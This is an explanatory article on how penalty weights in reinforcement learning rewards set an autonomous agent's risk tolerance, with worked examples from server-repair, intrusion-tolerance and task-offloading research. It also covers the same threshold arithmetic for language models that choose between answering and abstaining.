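# Setting an autonomous agent's risk tolerance through reward weights: penalising service disruption more than other costs

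## What a weighted reward is and what it has to do with risk

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, acts on a system, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the long-run total. A penalty or cost is a negative reward. Engineers build such agents to decide how many servers a website needs or when to repair a machine. Ericsson's *Bringing reinforcement learning solutions to action in telecom networks* lists antenna tilt and transmission power among the settings an agent could control. Many of these decisions can go wrong in ways that users notice. The size of the penalty for that outcome, relative to the other numbers in the reward, determines how much the agent gives up to avoid it.

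An agent that looks after a group of servers may have to decide what to do when one of them might be faulty. Restarting the server cuts off its users for a short time, but if there really is a fault, a longer outage may follow if the agent leaves it alone. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A prediction system put the probability that one machine would soon fail at 0.7, and nobody acted on the warning. About 31 hours later the machine crashed and took 17 virtual machines (rented computers that share one physical host) offline. The control software probed the machine, tried to restart it, and after about an hour and a quarter recreated the virtual machines elsewhere. Levy and colleagues regard false alarms as unavoidable, so moving customers after every warning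 would interrupt some whose machine was healthy.

*Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) models a similar problem mathematically and introduces most of the vocabulary needed here. A service runs on several copies, or replicas, and answers correctly as long as no more than a set number of them, *f*, are faulty at once. The *state* is the condition of the system at a given moment, written as a list with a 1 for each faulty replica and a 0 for each healthy one. An *action* is a choice, for every replica, between restarting it with a new operating system and waiting. A faulty replica stays faulty until the agent restarts it, and it can raise the probability that others fail. The agent cannot see the state, so it uses a count of failure alerts for each replica to work out how probable each combination of faults is. A *policy* is the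 rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

Faults occur at random, so the same policy earns different total rewards on different days. The agent therefore aims to maximise the *expected total reward*, the average over all possible outcomes. Suppose that a restart interrupts service for one minute, an unrepaired fault interrupts it for twenty, and each lost minute brings a reward of −1. If the alerts indicate a 10% chance of a fault, the expected total is −2 for waiting and −1 for restarting, so restarting is better. If the chance is 1%, the expected total for waiting is only −0.2, so waiting is better. The agent's action threshold, the probability of a fault above which it intervenes, lies between 1% and 10%.

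The *discount factor*, usually written γ, is a number no greater than one that sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power *t* before it is added to the total. In the example, suppose the twenty-minute outage begins twenty steps after the decision and its whole penalty applies at that point. With γ = 0.99, the penalty of 20 shrinks to about 16, and at a one-in-ten chance of a fault, restarting is still the better choice. With γ = 0.9, it shrinks to about 2.4, the expected penalty for waiting falls to 0.24, and waiting becomes the better choice. Because the restart's penalty comes immediately and the outage's comes later, lowering γ makes the agent more tolerant of outages even if the designer changes none of the penalties.

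### The terms of the sum

Real systems have more at stake than lost minutes. Designers usually list what they care about, give each item a number, and add:

r = gain − w₁ · (disruption) − w₂ · (money) − w₃ · (needless actions)

Here r is the reward for one step and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the penalty weights.

*Gain* is what the service exists to provide, such as requests answered or jobs finished on time. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Dynamic Management of Structured Parallel Farm Skeletons on Serverless Platforms*, Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026) track the share of image-processing tasks that meet a deadline set at twice the expected processing time.

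*Disruption* covers any period in which users cannot use the service or get it below the promised quality. The designer has to pick a unit for measuring it, and that choice affects how the agent behaves. Azure's team counted interruptions instead of minutes of downtime. Levy and colleagues explain that long outages had become rare, that a database may need time to recover from even a brief interruption, and that customers can find frequent short breaks more annoying than one long one. An agent that minimises this count treats a two-minute break the same as a two-hour one.

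*Money* is the running cost of the agent's choices, mainly the machines it keeps switched on. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines money and disruption in the reward for an autoscaler, a program that adds and removes replicas as traffic changes. Every 15 seconds, the agent loses 0.01 for each running replica, and a further 1.0 if the service is breaking its promised level, meaning that responses are too slow or more than 5% of requests fail. The weights set an exchange rate between disruption and money, with one violation counting as much as running a spare replica for 100 steps, or 25 minutes.

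*Needless actions* are interventions that achieved nothing. *NimbusGuard* (2026), another autoscaler, subtracts 0.3 for unnecessary scaling and 0.5 for thrashing (rapidly alternating between adding and removing capacity). The disruption and money terms measure outcomes that someone cares about for their own sake, whereas a penalty on an action is often advice on how to behave. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, warn that advisory rewards can change which policy scores best, sometimes disastrously, and recommend that designers write them down separately from the outcomes they want.

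Few rewards contain all four terms. Hammar and Li's has no term for gain or money, but it adds a separate penalty for every faulty replica left running. Azure penalised only interruptions. Spare capacity also mattered there, but Levy and colleagues found it hard to express for a single machine, so they capped the number of machines that could be out of use at one time. Anything that has neither a term in the sum nor a cap like this has a weight of zero.

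### Why only the ratios count

The absolute size of the weights doesn't affect what an ideal learner does, meaning one that always finds the best policy for its reward. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) gives a small cloud example with penalties of 1000 for a failed request, 10 for moving a request to a backup machine, and 3 for a local repair. Multiplying all three by ten keeps their ratios the same, so a failed request still carries the same penalty as a hundred moves and the best policy doesn't change.

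Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies the expected total of every policy by c, so the best policy stays the best. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) derives this from the linearity of expectation, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists positive scaling among the changes to a reward that preserve its best policies. The gain must be multiplied too. It has an unwritten weight of 1 in the formula above, so multiplying only w₁, w₂ and w₃ by ten reduces the gain's relative weight. Because only the ratios between the weights matter, a designer can always fix one weight at 1 and vary the others, as Hammar and Li do with the charge for restarting a healthy replica.

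*An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when an event actually ends the task. In a task that never ends, every policy collects the same extra amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But if training stops whenever the service goes down, adding 1 per step rewards the agent for every step the service stays up. This acts as an extra penalty on outages that isn't shown in the weights. Subtracting 1 per step can instead lead the agent to prefer an early crash.

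In practice, the size of the rewards also affects training. Many learning methods adjust the policy by an amount that grows with the rewards, so rewards ten times larger can make training unstable. Zhang and colleagues keep their rewards between −1 and 0 because this steadies training for all six of the algorithms they compare. Designers can therefore choose the overall scale of the weights to suit the learning method, and set the agent's priorities through the ratios between them.

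### From ratios to risk

A ratio between two weights becomes a statement about risk as soon as one of the outcomes is uncertain. Knox and colleagues give a method for reading it off. Take three outcomes: a good one, a bad one, and a middling one that the agent can have for certain. Then find the probability p of the good outcome at which the gamble and the certainty have the same expected total:

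G(middling) = p · G(good) + (1 − p) · G(bad)

G is the total reward of each outcome. In the driving example, the car can stay parked, arrive, or crash on the way. Driving stops being better than staying parked when the proportion of trips that end in a crash reaches 1 − p.

The same calculation works for the servers. If an update that speeds up the service is worth 5, an outage caused by a failed update is worth −1000, and leaving the software alone is worth 0, then updating has an expected reward of zero when the chance of an outage is 5 in 1005, or about 0.5%. An agent with this reward installs an update with a 0.4% risk of an outage and refuses one with a 0.6% risk. Doubling the outage penalty lowers the limit to about 0.25%, and doubling the value of the update as well returns it to about 0.5%.

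Risk tolerance here means the probability of a named harm that the agent accepts in return for a given gain. A designer who sets the weights to 1000 and 5 has chosen such a probability, even if nobody calculated it, and an operator can compare it with the risk they would accept themselves. But the calculation uses averages, so it treats a certain loss of 10 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1000 as equal. An operator who minds the rare disaster more than the certain loss needs a risk-sensitive objective, not just a larger weight.

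### Two sources of disruption

Users lose service for two different reasons in the restart case. Either a fault takes the server down because the agent did not stop it, or the agent takes the server down itself. Hammar and Li put both into a single term. Their cost for one step charges λ if the replicas that are faulty or restarting together outnumber the tolerated *f*, η for each faulty replica left alone, and 1 for each healthy replica restarted. With four replicas, a tolerance of one, and a fault in replica 1, the arithmetic goes like this:

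| Action | Faulty or restarting | Cost of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | η |
| Restart replica 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Restart replica 2 by mistake | 2 | λ + η + 1 |
| Restart all four | 4 | λ + 3 |

Waiting incurs no disruption penalty on this step, but the fault remains and a second one would push the count over the limit. Restarting everything clears the fault at once but causes the outage the agent is meant to prevent. A larger λ increases the penalty for both kinds of disruption, so it doesn't simply make the agent restart more or less. It tends to favour restarts that come early and one at a time.

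Azure's cost likewise added up interruptions whatever their cause, including those on the machines that received the moved customers. People do not always count interruptions equally. Levy and colleagues report that customers harmed by a repair action may complain, and that developers then tend to rewrite the rule without testing whether the change reduces interruptions overall. Nobody complains about an outage that the repair prevented. An operator may have good reason to give more weight to the interruptions it causes, since it has to answer for them, but the reward then needs two disruption terms with separate weights.

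The existence of two sources also explains why "conservative" causes so much confusion in this field. In ordinary speech a conservative agent does less, but a cautious autoscaler does more, because it buys spare capacity before anyone needs it. Cloud users do the same when they set limits by hand. Findeisen, Świderski and colleagues (2020) observe in *Autopilot* that users request more than a job needs because a job that exceeds its limit may be slowed or killed. A cautious repair agent, by contrast, waits for stronger evidence before it interrupts anyone. Waiting has a drawback too, because according to *Deoxys* (2024), a paper on repairing unhealthy machines in large clouds, finding the root cause of a failure can take hours or even days, far too long to leave customers without service.

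Papers use "conservative" in different ways. Zhang and colleagues say that a controller scales "conservatively" when it keeps fewer replicas, which is caution about money. *BALLAST* (2025) concerns groups of servers that elect a new leader when the current one stops responding. Its "conservative" setting waits longer before calling an election, which avoids unnecessary elections but prolongs the time without a leader. The word is therefore clear only when the harm being avoided is named. A conservative policy gives up gains elsewhere to make that harm rarer, and it may well make another harm more common.

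Whoever sets the weights often does not bear the harm. The operator pays for spare servers, while users endure the outage and seldom see the reward function. Anyone who runs or depends on such an agent therefore has reason to ask how its designers chose the weights, how the weights affect its behaviour, and who can change them once it is running.

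## How penalty weights decide when an agent acts

An agent that looks after servers rarely knows for certain that one is faulty. It estimates the probability of a fault from the alerts it receives, and restarts the server once that probability reaches a value called the action threshold. A short calculation gives this threshold from the penalty weights.

Call F the extra cost of restarting a healthy server rather than leaving it alone. Call M the extra cost of leaving a faulty server alone rather than restarting it. If b is the probability of a fault, restarting has the lower expected cost when b · M is greater than (1 − b) · F. Rearranging gives:

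restart when b > F / (F + M)

If a restart loses one minute of service and an unrepaired fault loses twenty, then F, the penalty for an unneeded restart, is 1. M, the extra penalty for not restarting a faulty server, is 19 rather than 20 because the restart would also have lost a minute. The agent's threshold for restarting is therefore a fault probability of 1/20, or 5%. If the outage lasted forty minutes, the threshold would be 2.5%.

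Charles Elkan published this rule for classifiers in 2001, in work on cost-sensitive learning, which covers cases where some mistakes are worse than others. For example, if deleting a genuine message is 99 times as bad as letting one piece of spam through, a spam filter should delete a message only when the probability that it is spam is above 99%.

F and M stay the same from one message to the next for a spam filter, but they vary for a server because the harm a restart does depends on how many other servers are working at the time.

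### How spare capacity changes the threshold

Hammar and Li's cost function weights disruption by λ, unrepaired faults by η and needless restarts by 1, and these weights affect when the agent restarts a replica. If a replica is faulty with probability b and we consider only the current step, the threshold value of b for restarting it also depends on how many of the other replicas are down, meaning faulty or restarting.

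Suppose fewer than *f* of the others are down, so the service can spare this replica. Waiting has an expected cost of ηb and restarting has an expected cost of 1 − b. Neither includes λ, because the service stays up either way. The agent should restart when

b > 1 / (1 + η)

which is 0.33 for η = 2.

Now suppose exactly *f* of the others are down. The service works only if this replica does. Restarting it causes an outage for certain, so the expected cost is λ + (1 − b). Waiting causes an outage only if the replica is already faulty, so the expected cost is (λ + η)b. The agent should restart when

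b > (1 + λ) / (1 + η + λ)

With η = 2 and λ = 10, the threshold is 11/13, or about 0.85. Alerts that would have justified a restart a moment earlier are now far from enough.

If more than *f* of the other replicas are down, users have already lost the service. The agent incurs λ whatever it does with this replica, so λ cancels out and the threshold falls back to 0.33.

The effect of each weight is easier to see in odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. The agent acts when the odds exceed 1/η if there is a spare replica, or (1 + λ)/η if there is none. The disruption weight λ multiplies the required odds by 1 + λ only when there is no spare. Raising the failure weight η lowers the threshold in both cases. A designer who has set λ to 10 and wants the agent to restart the last working replica at even odds would have to raise η from 2 to 11.

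### Looking beyond the current step

A calculation that covers only one step leaves out an important reason to repair faults early. A fault that is harmless now uses up spare capacity the service may need later.

Suppose the service tolerates one replica being down. One replica may be faulty, and another is healthy but has a 10% chance of failing before the next step. (In Hammar and Li's simulations, a replica's chance of failing rises from 5% to 10% when one replica it depends on is faulty.) If the agent waits and both replicas turn out to be faulty, the service goes down. Restarting one then can't prevent the outage, because a restarting replica also counts as down. Waiting therefore adds 0.1λb to the expected cost, and the threshold with a spare replica becomes 1/(1 + η + 0.1λ).

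With η = 2, the thresholds are as follows:

| λ | Spare replica, current step only | Spare replica, with the next step's outage risk | No spare replica, current step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.98 |

A heavier disruption weight makes the agent quicker to restart while the service has replicas to spare, and slower once it has none.

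### How the agent's belief changes

The agent compares the threshold with a probability that it has to keep up to date. Hammar and Stadler (2024) show how this works for a service under attack in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*. In their system, TOLERANCE, each replica has its own controller. Once a minute, the controller counts the alerts from an intrusion detector and decides whether to replace the replica's software with a clean copy.

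The controller updates its belief in two stages. First it allows for what may have happened since the last decision. In the TOLERANCE experiments, an attacker has a 10% chance per minute of breaking into a healthy replica, and a compromised one has a 2% chance of being cleaned by a routine software update. If the belief was 5%, it rises to 0.98 × 5% + 0.10 × 95%, or about 14%, before the controller has looked at a single alert. (This ignores crashes, which are very rare in the experiments.)

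The controller then updates its belief using the alerts. Suppose the number of alerts it receives is four times as likely on a compromised replica as on a healthy one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a compromise by four, which raises the belief from 14% to 40%. If the next minute brings the same number of alerts, the belief drifts up to 45% before they are counted and rises to 77% after. A controller whose penalty weights give a threshold of 0.5 restarts the replica after the second minute, while one with a threshold of 0.35 would have restarted it after the first, so the higher threshold leaves a compromised replica exposed for an extra minute.

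The cost that each TOLERANCE controller minimises is

cost of a step = η · s · (1 − a) + a

where s is 1 if the replica is compromised and a is 1 if the controller restarts it. The weight η is at least 1. Service disruption has no term of its own here, because a second controller adds replicas to keep availability above a set floor.

This cost looks almost the same as Hammar and Li's, but it adds 1 for every restart, including necessary ones. F is still 1, while M falls from η to η − 1, so the one-step threshold is 1/η. With η = 2, the agent restarts at a threshold of 0.5 rather than 0.33. The same weight can therefore produce different levels of caution in two systems, and anyone who copies a value from one paper into another reward should recalculate the threshold.

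### Why one threshold is enough

Hammar and Stadler prove that, under certain conditions, at least one optimal policy is a threshold rule, under which the agent restarts when its belief is at or above the threshold and waits when it is below. A more complicated rule, such as restarting at a belief of 40%, waiting at 60% and restarting again at 80%, would do no better under those conditions.

The threshold arises because the expected totals for restarting and waiting change differently with the belief. Restarting adds a penalty of 1 whatever the belief is and leaves the replica as good as new, so its total hardly depends on the earlier belief. The total for waiting rises with the probability of compromise, because a likelier compromise means a higher expected penalty now and a greater chance of needing a restart later. A rising curve crosses a nearly flat line at most once, and the threshold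 is the belief at which they cross.

Hammar and Stadler express the threshold as

(1 − W) / η

where W is the difference between the expected future cost after waiting and the expected future cost after restarting. W itself depends on the belief, so the formula doesn't give the answer directly, but it shows what looking ahead does. A positive W lowers the threshold below the one-step value of 1/η.

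Some versions of TOLERANCE also restart every replica on a fixed schedule. At the last decision before a scheduled restart, waiting has no lasting consequences, so W is zero and the threshold is 0.5. One decision earlier, restarting costs 1 now and leaves a 10% chance of a compromise in the following minute, with an expected cost of 0.2. Waiting costs 2b now and, if no informative alerts arrive in between, leaves a 0.1 + 0.88b chance of a compromise in the following minute, with an expected cost of 0.2 + 1.76b. Restarting is better when 3.76b is greater than 1, so the threshold is about 0.27. With η still at 2, looking one minute further ahead almost halves the probability at which the agent acts.

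The proof assumes that attacks, updates and crashes all have probabilities strictly between zero and one, and that the probabilities of an attack and of an update in any step add up to at most one. A compromised replica must be sufficiently more likely to crash than a healthy one, and any number of alerts must be possible whether the replica is healthy or compromised. The proof also assumes that a higher number of alerts is always stronger evidence of a compromise. This assumption is the most likely to fail in practice, because some attacks are quiet and some harmless activity is noisy. Hammar and Stadler note that a threshold can still come close to the best policy when it fails, but they can't guarantee this.

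The result also makes a good policy much easier to find. A program can search for one threshold, or a short list of thresholds if there is a restart schedule, instead of searching through every possible rule. With a scheduled restart every 15 steps, an exact method took 237 minutes to reach an average cost of 0.17, while a simple search over thresholds reached the same average in 9 minutes. With no schedule, the exact method had not finished after 10,000 minutes.

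PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did less well. With a restart every five steps, it settled at an average cost of 0.18 after 28 minutes of training, compared with a minimum possible cost of 0.12. The formulas describe the best policy for a given set of weights, but a trained agent may fall some way short of it.

### What the experiments measured

Hammar and Stadler ran TOLERANCE on a cluster of physical servers and attacked it with ten types of intrusion, with η fixed at 2. They compared it with systems that restart replicas on a schedule and with one that never restarts them. The results for a service that starts with three replicas were:

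| Policy | Availability | Average minutes from break-in to restart | Share of time spent restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 | 9% |
| Restart every 15 minutes | 97% | 6.1 | 6.5% |
| Restart every 25 minutes | 93% | 8.6 | 4% |
| Never restart | 8% | 1,000 | 0% |

TOLERANCE restarted replicas somewhat more often than the fixed schedules, but most of its advantage came from timing. It responded to a break-in more than four times as fast as the 15-minute schedule while spending less than 1.5 times as long on restarts. Its second controller, which can add replicas, may account for part of the gain in availability, but a scheduled system that also added replicas when alerts were unusually frequent reached only 95% availability with the 15-minute schedule and 94% with the 25-minute one.

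These figures depend on how well the controller can tell an attack from ordinary activity. The threshold applies to the controller's own estimate, so if it estimates 50% when only 20% of replicas are compromised, a threshold of 0.5 works like one of 0.2. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that an attacker who triggers many false alerts could repeatedly push the estimate over the threshold and make TOLERANCE take down healthy replicas.

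Hammar and Li test an agent that plans instead of learning a policy by trial and error. At each step, it simulates the next few steps for each available choice and takes the one with the lowest estimated cost. The weights enter this calculation in the same way. Hammar and Li compare the agent with a simple rule that restarts any replica whose probability of being faulty exceeds 0.9.

The simulations used η = 0.2 and two values of λ. With seven replicas and λ = 1.5, planning reduced the total cost from 56.8 to 38.2, about a third. With λ = 20, it reduced the cost from 288.7 to 86.7, or 70%. The one-step formulas may explain why the simple rule, a fixed threshold of 0.9, did so much worse when λ was high. With λ = 20 and η = 0.2, the agent should restart at 0.83 if the service has a spare replica and at 0.99 if it has none. The fixed threshold therefore triggers restarts too late when there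 is a spare and too early when there is none, and at λ = 20 each premature restart incurs a large penalty.

The heavier weight also created a coordination problem. In large systems, the replicas' agents all decide at the same time, so each has to guess which others are about to restart to judge whether there is capacity to spare. With 70 replicas and λ = 20, agents that assumed all the others would follow the 0.9 rule had a cost of 590.6, compared with 413.2 when every agent followed that rule. The cost fell below that of the rule when agents instead used predictions from a neural network trained on the decisions of well-coordinated agents.

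Hammar and Li then ran their agents on real replicas with λ = 20 and η = 0.2, in steps of 30 seconds. With ten replicas, the 0.9 rule had a cost of 209. The cost fell to 173 when agents decided simultaneously, and to 146 when they decided in turn, each knowing the earlier choices. The agents that took turns restarted a faulty replica after 1.3 steps on average, or about 40 seconds. A policy that restarted each replica every 20 steps took 15.1 steps, or about seven and a half minutes. Across the testbed runs, planning reduced costs by up to 45% compared with restarting on a schedule.

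All the testbed runs used the same weights, so they show which method handles a given trade-off best, but not how much doubling λ would change when the agents restart. The simulations do vary λ, but they report only total costs. These rise with λ even if the agents behave as before, because λ is part of the total.

### The same arithmetic in language models

A language model that answers questions can similarly either give an answer that may be wrong or respond "I don't know". Researchers have trained models with different penalties for wrong answers, and their results show how closely a trained system follows the threshold its reward implies.

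Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and abstaining earns 0. If the model is right with probability q, answering has an expected reward of q − c(1 − q). This is greater than zero when

q > c / (1 + c)

The model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if c = 1, but only when it is more than 90% sure if c = 9. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trace the rule to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a pattern recognition system should refuse to classify an input.

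*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) uses the rule to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". That sets c to zero, so the threshold is also zero and even a wild guess is worth making. Nine of the ten popular tests reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

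Kalai and colleagues propose putting a *confidence target* t in the instructions. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because it loses t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Substituting this penalty for c in the formula above gives a threshold of exactly t. They argue that the target should be explicit because different uses call for different levels of caution. A model given the target can adjust to it instead of settling on a single compromise.

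Their proposal concerns tests, but other researchers have used the same scores as rewards in training. The simplest version gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, this fixes the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), models trained with low penalties answered broadly, while models trained separately with higher penalties answered only the cases they judged more reliable. A single model given the penalty in its instructions also responded to it, but its behaviour varied far less than that of the separately trained models.

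He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a reason why earlier attempts to train one model for all targets had failed. The usual training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. It also divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If a group has four right answers scoring +1 and four wrong ones scoring −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the right answers get a training signal of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the wrong answers score −9 instead, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the signals are still +1 and −1 despite the larger penalty.

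Only a group that contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserves some information about the penalty, and such groups were rare. He and colleagues left out the division. They also scaled down all the rewards for high targets as training went on, so that very large penalties wouldn't dominate it. This didn't move the threshold, because they multiplied the reward for every outcome by the same number. Their model then responded to the target. As they raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%. Both changes are in the right direction, but at the highest target about one in five of the model's answers was still wrong, when the target allowed one in ten.

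Models also have a threshold when nobody has given them one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, a model from Google, became more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below about 39%. Solving the formula for c at this threshold gives a penalty of about 0.6 for a wrong answer. When the instructions set a threshold, Gemma followed it only in part. A rise of one percentage point in its confidence offset a rise of only about two thirds of a point in the threshold. An operator can do the same for a server agent by observing the probability at which it starts to act and calculating the ratio of costs that would justify acting at that point.

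The threshold can also apply to the model's behaviour as a whole instead of to individual decisions. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model that solved about 70% of a set of grade-school maths problems. If a model had that success rate on every problem, answering would stop being worthwhile once the penalty reached 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. In two training runs with a penalty of about 9, the model learned to abstain almost everywhere, answering at most 3% of new problems. If it had followed the formula, which gives a threshold of 0.9 for that penalty, it would have kept answering the problems it solved more than 90% of the time.

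In one run with a penalty of about 3, slightly above the break-even point, the model kept answering. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute such results to a race between two effects during training. Practice improves the model's answers, which makes answering more worthwhile, but a heavy penalty makes attempts rarer, which leaves less to practise on. If the attempts stop first, the model never gets the practice that could have made it good enough. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a mathematical theory of such collapses and presents it as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. A heavy penalty could similarly stop an agent from restarting any servers early in training, leaving it no chance to learn which restarts are worthwhile.

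## Why the weights on paper are not the weights the agent obeys

A reward function may list a penalty of 10 for an event, but the agent loses exactly 10 only if the event changes nothing else in the reward. The agent may also lose a bonus, receive a second penalty for the same harm, or avoid later penalties because the event ends the episode (one run of the task during training). The *effective weight* of an event is how much less total reward the agent receives if the event happens than if it doesn't.

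In *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum*, Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru (2026) built simulated systems small enough to measure the difference exactly. They studied task offloading, which means deciding where a small device's computing job should run. A sensor in a factory or hospital can send its job to an edge server, a small machine nearby, or to a cloud data centre further away. Edge servers answer faster but have little capacity, so when they are busy the agent has to choose which jobs to protect.

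### The offloading system

The simplest of the four systems has two edge servers and runs for 200 steps, with one task arriving at each step. Half the tasks are critical and must finish within 50 milliseconds. The other half are analytics tasks, which must finish within 90. An idle server takes 30 milliseconds and each task already in its queue adds 15, so a critical task can wait behind at most one other task, and an analytics task behind at most four. Background work from other devices brings the average load up to the servers' full capacity. Tasks sent to the cloud always miss their deadlines in this system, but sending them there keeps the queues short, so the agent sometimes gives up one task to save later ones.

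The operator gives a late critical task a weight of 10 and a late analytics task a weight of 2. Golla and colleagues score every policy by the average weight it loses per task, which they call the SLA cost. The agent learns from a slightly different reward. It earns 1 for each task that finishes on time, takes a penalty for each late one, and loses 0.1 for each task it sends to the cloud.

Dynamic programming solves this system exactly by working backwards from the last step to find the best action in every possible state. Running it with the operator's weights gives the lowest SLA cost that any policy can reach. Running it with a given reward gives the policy that a perfect learner of that reward would end up with, so any SLA cost above the minimum under that policy is due to the reward. If a trained agent has a higher SLA cost than that policy, the difference is due to learning.

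### What a bonus does to a penalty

The agent receives a bonus β when a task is on time and a penalty w_c when a task of class c is late, so being late rather than on time lowers its reward by w_c + β. If the bonus is 1 and the penalties are 10 for a critical task and 2 for an analytics task, the reductions are 11 and 3. The operator wanted a critical task to count five times as much as an analytics task, but it counts only 3.7 times as much.

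Golla and colleagues state this as a proposition about whole episodes. For any policy,

expected total reward = Tβ − T · Σ p_c (w_c + β) v_c − κn

T is the number of steps, p_c is the share of tasks in class c, v_c is the proportion of those tasks that finish late, κ is the charge for using the cloud and n is the expected number of tasks sent to the cloud. The sum runs over the classes. Tβ is the same for every policy, so the best policy minimises the other two terms, and w_c appears in those terms only together with β. The proof assumes that the agent's actions don't affect how many tasks of each class arrive. An agent that could turn tasks away would need a separate calculation.

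The correction follows directly. For the effective weights to match the operator's weights e_c, w_c + β has to be proportional to e_c, so

w_c = αe_c − β

for some scale factor α. Golla and colleagues choose α so that the average penalty stays at 6, as it was before. The operator's weights also average 6, so 6α − 1 = 6 and α = 7/6. The corrected penalties are 10.67 for a critical task and 1.33 for an analytics task. Adding the bonus back gives 11.67 and 2.33, a ratio of exactly five. Removing the bonus and using 10 and 2 as they stand would produce the same ranking of policies, apart from the small cloud charge.

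A bonus distorts the ratios more when one of the penalties is small. The two largest systems have three classes with operator weights of 10, 4 and 1. A bonus of 1 changes these to 11, 5 and 2, so the most critical class counts 5.5 times as much as the least critical instead of 10 times.

If every class has the same penalty, the bonus does no further damage, because all the effective weights rise together. But the agent then has no reason to protect critical tasks in particular, and the best policy for this reward simply minimises the number of late tasks. The table gives the SLA cost a perfect learner would reach with each reward, as a percentage above the lowest possible cost:

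| System | One penalty for all classes | Operator's weights | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 servers, 2 classes | 95% | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| 3 servers, 2 classes | 65% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 servers, 3 classes | 116% | 10.4% | under 0.1% |
| 4 servers, 3 classes | 118% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

The corrected weights never end up more than 0.13% above the optimum, and the cloud charge accounts for the remaining gap. In most of these systems, giving each class its own penalty matters far more than correcting for the bonus.

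The results change when the operator's priorities are more extreme. Golla and colleagues varied the relative importance of the two classes in the smallest system from a ratio of 1 to 50, keeping the average penalty at 6. A single penalty is optimal when the classes are equally important, but its result is 17% above the optimum at a ratio of 2 and 589% above it at 50. The uncorrected operator weights stay within 1.5% of the optimum up to a ratio of 10 but are 27% above it at 50. At that ratio they are about 11.76 and 0.24, and the bonus of 1 for a task on time effectively raises them to 12.76 and 1.24, a ratio of about 10. The corrected weights are still within 1% of the optimum. They include an analytics penalty of about −0.73, so a late task earns 0.73. Lateness is still discouraged because a task on time earns 1, which is 0.27 more.

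### What the trained agents did

Golla and colleagues then trained agents with PPO in the smallest system, using ten random seeds for each reward. The average results were:

| Reward | Critical tasks late | Analytics tasks late | All tasks late | SLA cost above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty for all | 11.3% | 0.2% | 5.8% | 117% |
| Operator's weights | 2.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 11% |
| Corrected weights | 2.7% | 14.8% | 8.8% | 9% |
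| Best possible policy | 2.1% | 15.8% | 8.9% | 0% |

With the operator's weights, the agents missed about a quarter as many critical tasks, but the share of all tasks that finished late rose from 5.8% to 8.7%. An operator who monitored only the overall failure rate would conclude that the new reward made the service worse. The higher total comes from the priorities, since even the best possible policy misses 8.9%.

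The difference between the operator's weights and the corrected ones is too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. A perfect learner would gain only 1% from the correction in this system, while the agents were about 10% from the optimum. Another algorithm, A2C, learned so poorly that even choosing between one penalty and the operator's weights made no significant difference to its SLA cost.

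In the three larger systems, agents with either set of class penalties ended 41% to 76% above the optimum on average. A perfect learner of the corrected reward would be almost at the optimum, so for agents with that reward, nearly all of the gap comes from learning. In the largest system, most of that gap came from critical tasks, of which the agents missed 2.6% and the best policy missed 1.0%. Neither training ten times as long nor letting the agent adjust its own penalties closed the gap. A simple rule, tuned using the exact model, did better than the agents' average in all three systems. Raising the critical penalty to reduce the missed tasks would alter a reward that already has the right ratios.

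The same check works on a much smaller problem. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and can fall into a pit, which ends the episode. When students raise the reward for the pit to +5, the agent ends up there in all ten runs, even though, by exact calculation, the pit is the better destination only when its reward is above 7.774. The agent falls in because the pit is nearer and ends the episode before the agent has found the goal.

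### Bonuses that disappear during a violation

Some published rewards contain the same kind of bonus. Golla and colleagues point to a cloud scheduler by Yamsani and Chenna Reddy that uses different penalties for Gold, Silver and Bronze customers but also adds a success bonus, which brings the three tiers' effective weights closer together.

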